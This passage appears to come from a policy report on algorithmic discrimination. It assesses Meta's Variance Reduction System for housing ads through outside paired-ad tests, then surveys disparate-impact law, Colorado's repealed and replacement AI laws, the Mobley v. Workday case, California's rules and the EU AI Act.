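Meta could also meet its targets without changing how it delivers its largest ads. The targets count an ad with a thousand showings the same as one with a million, and allow 19% of the larger group of ads to exceed the 10% limit for race. The researchers looked at about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, because Meta publishes data on their size. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. Housing ads may be distributed differently, and the researchers didn't find that Meta had favored small ads. They recommend separate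 targets for small and large advertisers to prevent this.

The settlement also allows levelling down. If an ad reaches too many white users, Meta can show it to fewer of them without showing it to more users of other races.

The settlement's requirements for VRS cover only sex and race, though Meta later added age, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. The settlement's limits on targeting also cover religion, disability, family status and national origin, all of which were part of the government's complaint. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that VRS also doesn't address intersectional discrimination.

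### What happened to real ads

To measure VRS from outside Meta, Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical ads and turned the system on for one ad in each pair by labelling it as a housing ad. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex.

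Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) reduced racial variance, which was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it in all 18 pairs of ads. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads without VRS, so Meta's high scores for sex may owe less to the new system than they seem to.

These variance figures are somewhat circular because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. The shift in who saw the ads is real, but the test can't confirm that VRS moved the audiences closer to Meta's actual baseline.

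The effects on reach and cost don't depend on that estimate. With VRS on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. The hair-product ad, which would normally go mostly to Black women, shows how reach could fall. In four of its six pairs, VRS levelled down by reducing the ad's reach in both of the groups being compared. In one of those pairs, the ad reached 268 fewer Black users and 36 fewer white users for the same $20.

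These campaigns were small and short, and none advertised housing. The two ads in each pair also went to different audiences, so other advertisers' bids may explain some of the difference. The average effect could be smaller or larger for a property company that spends thousands of dollars over several months. Still, *Into the Unknown* (2026), citing earlier work, also describes VRS as significantly more expensive for advertisers.

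Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did, and at a lower cost, so making an audience fairer doesn't have to make it smaller. But ordinary advertisers can't easily copy the method, because Meta doesn't let housing advertisers target by sex and most advertisers don't know their audience's race. The researchers suggest that Meta could split budgets itself, using the estimates it already makes. That would use race more openly than VRS does, and Meta's lawyers might object.

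The government and Meta have described the system more favorably. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that VRS would "substantially reduce the variances" in housing ads. Austin (2023), writing for Meta in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, said that the people who see an ad would more closely reflect the eligible audience, and cited Guidehouse's verification. The outside test broadly supports both statements, but neither addresses how many people see the ads or what advertisers pay. Guidehouse received no data on costs.

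### Job and credit ads

Meta extended VRS to US employment and credit ads in October 2023 and said it would soon do the same for housing and employment ads in Canada. The settlement didn't require this, and its targets don't cover those ads.

Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad again with different labels. Without VRS, 60% to 65% of its showings went to Black users. When they labelled it as a housing ad, that share fell to 43% or 44%. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, it was still 55% to 60%. This suggests that Meta applies VRS much less strongly to ads that no court oversees. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, though. Meta could clear up the question by publishing its targets for job and credit ads.

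### After the court's oversight

The settlement and the court's power to enforce it were due to end on June 27, 2026. Meta and the government seem to have made no public statement about what happened next, so it isn't clear whether Meta still uses VRS for housing ads or what limits it applies.

Public reporting had stopped well before then. Guidehouse was supposed to review Meta's compliance every four months. As of December 2025, the Justice Department's case page listed no report after the fifth, which Guidehouse updated in December 2024. In December 2023, Austin's page carried a promise to post new reports as they came out, but nothing had been added by July 18, 2026. The reviews may have continued in private.

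There are some signs of continuity. *Into the Unknown*, from May 2026, describes VRS as still in use. Two days before the settlement was due to expire, advertisers still had to target housing, job and financial ads at all genders, according to Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation. They also generally had to include all adult ages, with an exception for credit ads in Europe. These rules limit what advertisers can choose, but the lawsuit was also about what Meta's algorithm does afterwards.

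Outsiders could find out more by repeating the paired-ad test. The original 72 ads cost $1,440 at most.

### Why some changes came faster

Publicity probably helped in face analysis, but it doesn't explain the differences between the cases very well. The manufacturer cooperated with Obermeyer and colleagues even though they didn't name it in their paper. Journalists and researchers named Facebook for years while problems with its ads persisted.

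The cost of the fix seems to explain more. A face-analysis company that reduces its errors on darker-skinned women has a better product to sell, and no other customer loses anything. The health software's manufacturer already had the diagnoses it needed to predict illness. Meta had to interfere with the ad auction that earns its money, and did so only once the government had a lawsuit ready. Even then, it chose a method that made advertisers pay more for each person they reached.

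Numerical targets helped produce a real change at Meta. Meta and the government agreed on them before the system launched, and Meta met them, whereas the Upstart monitorship ended without an agreed limit on lost accuracy. But a company under pressure tends to deliver what the target measures. A target for the number of people reached in each group, with a rule that the total mustn't fall, would have made it much harder for Meta to comply by showing housing ads to fewer people.

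Independent checks were most useful when the checkers could collect their own data. Anyone with suitable photos could repeat the face-analysis test, and any advertiser could run paired ads. Guidehouse's review covered far more ads than the researchers could afford to run, but it relied on Meta's totals and checked only the agreed targets. A reviewer who had Meta's data and also bought test ads could have caught both a false total and a rise in costs. The health-care study is the hardest to repeat because it needed thousands of patients' medical records, which few hospitals will give to someone testing their software.

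## How strong is the legal pressure now?

The US government's case against Meta relied partly on the doctrine of disparate impact, which federal agencies have since largely stopped using. Private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue companies, and new rules for automated decisions take effect in Colorado and California in January 2027 and in Europe that December.

### The federal retreat

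In April 2025 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*). According to the order, the doctrine pushes employers to consider race so that their statistics look right, which conflicts with the Constitution's promise of equal treatment.

Bank and employment regulators followed. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed Regulation B, and the Office of Legal Counsel issued a memo on Title VII, the employment-discrimination part of the Civil Rights Act. The memo guides the executive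 branch but doesn't bind courts.

The statutes remain in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still file a complaint with the EEOC, wait for a notice of the right to sue, and go to court. But the applicant loses the agency's help, including its power to demand an employer's records at no cost to the applicant, who needs them because one rejection isn't enough to calculate a selection rate.

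| Law | Can a private person sue over unequal effects? |
|---|---|
| Title VII (race, sex, religion and national origin in jobs) | Yes, under the 1991 amendment |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes for employees, but courts disagree about job applicants |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Yes, if a selection test screens out disabled people without a business need |
| Fair Housing Act (including home loans) | Yes, the Supreme Court held in 2015 |
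| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed, because Regulation B no longer recognizes such claims |
| California's Fair Employment and Housing Act | Yes |

A bank's mortgage model is therefore more exposed than its credit-card model, even if the two have the same disparity.

In *Ricci*, the firefighters' case, Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Supreme Court would sooner or later have to decide whether disparate impact is compatible with equal protection. If the Court sided with the Office of Legal Counsel, the ruling would end private plaintiffs' disparate-impact claims under Title VII as well as federal enforcement, and similar state laws would be in doubt.

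For now, states can act alone. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which the state had accused of failing to test its lending models for disparate impact. Earnest also agreed to set up a system for overseeing and testing its models.

### Colorado's first law

Colorado went further in 2024 by passing Senate Bill 24-205, which would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone sued. Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important services. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general. A company that followed the rules would have had a legal presumption in its favor.

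Businesses objected to the burden of Colorado's AI law. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, called it the country's most comprehensive AI law and its requirements "onerous" in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, the officials responsible for the law, both warned that a patchwork of state rules would make it hard to build a strong technology sector, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Legislators couldn't agree on amendments in 2025, so they moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

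On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The suit also relies on the Equal Protection Clause.

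The law never took effect. Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

A state working group proposed a much narrower law on March 17, before xAI sued, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). In late April, StateScoop (2026) reported that no legislator had yet turned the proposal into a bill. xAI's lawsuit may have sped up the repeal, but the state was already moving to narrow the law.

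### What replaced it

The new law is mostly about telling people what happened to them. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), from January 1, 2027:

- Developers must tell deployers what a tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, and what its known limitations are.
- Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool in the decision.
- If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer.
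- That person can ask to correct factual errors in their data. They can also ask a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Colorado's amended AI law doesn't require anyone to compare outcomes by race or sex. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy-rights group EPIC, reports that the amendment removed the duties to use reasonable care, run risk-management programs, conduct impact assessments and report to the attorney general. EPIC also objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use the tools it covers, and that people can't sue under it.

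The word "known" gives developers a reason not to test their hiring tools, because they may have to disclose a racial gap as a known limitation if they find one but have nothing to disclose if they never test.

The law exempts advertising, so it wouldn't cover an ad-delivery system like Meta's. It also exempts general chatbots that aren't marketed for important decisions, as long as their usage policies forbid using their output for such decisions. Insurers mostly follow a separate Colorado law, and health-care providers are largely exempt except when they hire.

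### Could the liability rules still prompt testing?

Some observers see the new law as an improvement. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the technology to its outcomes. The law's section on liability best supports this view.

In lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, that section requires the court to divide the fault between a tool's developer and its deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended or agreed, and the tool materially influenced the decision. The law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

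If a court awards rejected applicants $1 million and finds the software vendor 60% at fault, the vendor owes $600,000 and can't use a contract to shift that cost to the employer. The vendor can still buy insurance, though an insurer might ask about testing before setting a price.

The explanations could also lead to more lawsuits. A rejected applicant in Colorado will be able to find out the tool's name, and a lawyer who hears about the same tool from fifty applicants can start building a case.

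This could plausibly lead to more testing, but that is a prediction. The law doesn't say that testing reduces a company's share of the fault, and complying with it is no defense to a discrimination claim. Plaintiffs would also need evidence of a disparity. Companies must keep records, such as version numbers and changelogs, for three years to show that they complied, but the law doesn't specifically require them to record selection rates by group.

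### Who will enforce it, and when?

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a violation looks fixable, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's experience with its audit law suggests that enforcement on this scale won't find many violations.

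Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027. The office filed a first draft on August 11, 2026, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. It issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26, when the rules were still not final.

New York's law lets employers judge for themselves whether their software matters enough to be covered. Colorado's most important draft rule addresses this weakness by presuming that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision agreed with it. If software scores an applicant low and a recruiter reviews the score and rejects them, the employer would have to show that the recruiter decided independently.

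Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but only the employer has records of how the recruiter decided, so it makes some sense to ask the employer to produce them.

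Crenshaw also objects that deployers would have to name every source of their data and hand over people's scores, which could reveal how a model works. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, and complains that the state has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that other business groups also asked for more time. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

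Weiser's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. As Crenshaw points out, that statement doesn't bind anyone later, and Weiser's final term ends in January 2027.

The xAI lawsuit could delay enforcement further. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), which all sides had asked for, covers the 2024 law and any replacement passed in the same session. It works like this:

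1. Once the attorney general adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask the court to block the law.
2. The court decides whether to do so.
3. The attorney general can never act on violations that occur up to 14 days after that decision.

If the final rules came out on December 20 and the court ruled on April 1, the attorney general could not take action against companies for anything they did before April 16, even though the law would have been in force since January. EPIC thinks some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot, since the replacement law dropped many of the provisions xAI objected to. The case was still on hold under the order, and xAI's deadline depended on rules that didn't yet exist.

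Federal interest in the subject has continued since the repeal. In July 2026, the Trump administration singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in a proposal aimed at state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Legislators in other states might reasonably expect federal opposition if they copy the 2024 law.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private case is against a vendor, the software company Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

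None of those jobs were at Workday, so the case depends on whether a vendor can be liable for its customers' hiring. Federal job-discrimination laws cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer. Mobley argues that Workday is the employers' agent because they gave it a task that recruiters used to do, rejecting applicants.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco let the case proceed on that theory. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin rejected the alternative argument that Workday was liable as an "employment agency", and she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

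In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over join. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Approval at this stage requires only that the applicants' situations look similar enough, and Workday can later ask the court to undo it.

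The plaintiffs then added claims under California law. Workday replied that the state's law didn't protect people outside California applying for jobs elsewhere. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and other countries.

On June 22, 2026, the judge ruled that Workday could be liable under California law for what it allegedly did from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the right procedure to add it.

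These rulings determine what the plaintiffs may try to prove. As of the June ruling, no court had found that Workday's software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says it tests its products rigorously. It also says its technology considers only qualifications, not race, age or disability. This is the argument for fairness through unawareness, and it doesn't address the claim about employment gaps.

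The California ruling could matter to many other vendors, because many software companies are headquartered there. If it stands, an applicant in Ohio might be able to use California's law against a California vendor, regardless of any changes to federal disparate-impact law.

### What California rewards

California's employment rules are the clearest US example of a law that gives companies a reason to test. The state's Civil Rights Council adopted them in 2025, and they took effect that October. They confirm that the state's ban on job discrimination covers automated decision systems. They also treat a company as an employer's agent if it does work the employer would normally do, such as screening applicants.

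The rules don't require employers to test for bias, but whether they did is relevant in a lawsuit. The court can consider how good, recent and broad the test was, what it found and how the employer responded. Employers must keep their automated decision data for four years.

Having no test can now hurt an employer in court, as a bad result still can. The four years of data also make it easier for a plaintiff's expert to calculate selection rates for each job, even if the employer never did.

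The rules don't specify a metric or a passing score, so an employer could still present a test that makes its system look fairer than it is, perhaps by pooling all jobs together. The plaintiff can challenge the test's quality, which an applicant in New York can't do with a published summary. Judges will decide how much a good test helps the employer, but few if any have had to do so yet.

California also has privacy rules that apply to automated decisions from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law. The California rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, and only software that substantially replaces human judgment. These businesses generally have to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human. There is an exception for tools used only to judge whether someone can do a job, if they work for that purpose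 without unlawful discrimination.

An employer that wants this exception has a reason to collect evidence that its tool qualifies. It can also avoid the rules altogether if a trained person reviews the tool's output and other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. That may not be enough in Colorado, whose law also covers tools that only guide or assist a decision.

### Europe's duties on bias

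The EU's AI Act requires developers to look for bias. It treats most software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits as high-risk. The duties on such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the digital omnibus delayed them until December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028.

Developers of high-risk systems will then have to:

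- examine their training and test data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination
- take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- use data that represent the people the system is meant for
- tell deployers, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups
- limit feedback loops, if the system keeps learning after release, so that biased outputs don't become its future training data.

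A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. These fines are a much bigger threat than New York's $1,500 a day.

The duties are also vague. The Act doesn't set a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups, and the technical standards meant to fill in the details are late. For hiring and credit systems, developers check their own compliance, with no outside auditor. The focus on data also has limits, because a developer could use accurate, representative records and still predict the wrong thing, as happened with US health-care software that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs.

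Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A developer could therefore save money by releasing a product in November 2027 and changing it as little as possible, although the EU's existing discrimination laws would still apply.

### Does an expected law change behavior?

Some evidence suggests that legal pressure affects what companies do. Deng and colleagues found practitioners using upcoming regulation to win support for their work, and some New York employers dropped hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the audit law. Both findings come from interviews or reporting, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it is.

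Companies also respond to laws by fighting them. The best-documented effects of Colorado's 2024 act before its start date are a lawsuit and two years of lobbying. No published study seems to have measured whether the act led companies to test more models.

Much of the other commentary comes from law firms, which predicted heavy burdens under the 2024 act and now predict more lawsuits against vendors. They know the statutes well and may be right. But they also sell compliance advice, and their predictions of legal risk are poor evidence of what companies have done.

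Doubt about whether a law will survive can remove much of its effect. In the earlier example, delaying the hiring software for testing made financial sense for the vendor only if the chance of a lawsuit was above 12.5%. Suppose a new law would raise that chance from 5% to 20%. If the vendor is sure the law will take effect, the delay makes sense. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that legislators will repeal the law first, the overall chance of a lawsuit is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5%, or 11%, which is too low to justify the delay.

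Vendors that waited to prepare for new legal duties made the right choice in Colorado and, so far, in Europe, because the duties were later postponed or abolished. Companies that had already spent money preparing may therefore be slower to do so next time.

It is less clear whether repeal undoes the work companies have already done. A bank that has built a testing system may keep running it, because it has already paid most of the cost and other laws still apply. A national employer may also prefer one process that satisfies California to a different one for each state. But testing requires staff every year, and a manager looking for savings could cut it once the company's lawyers say it is optional. Researchers would need companies' testing records from before and after a repeal to find out, and no law requires companies to publish them.
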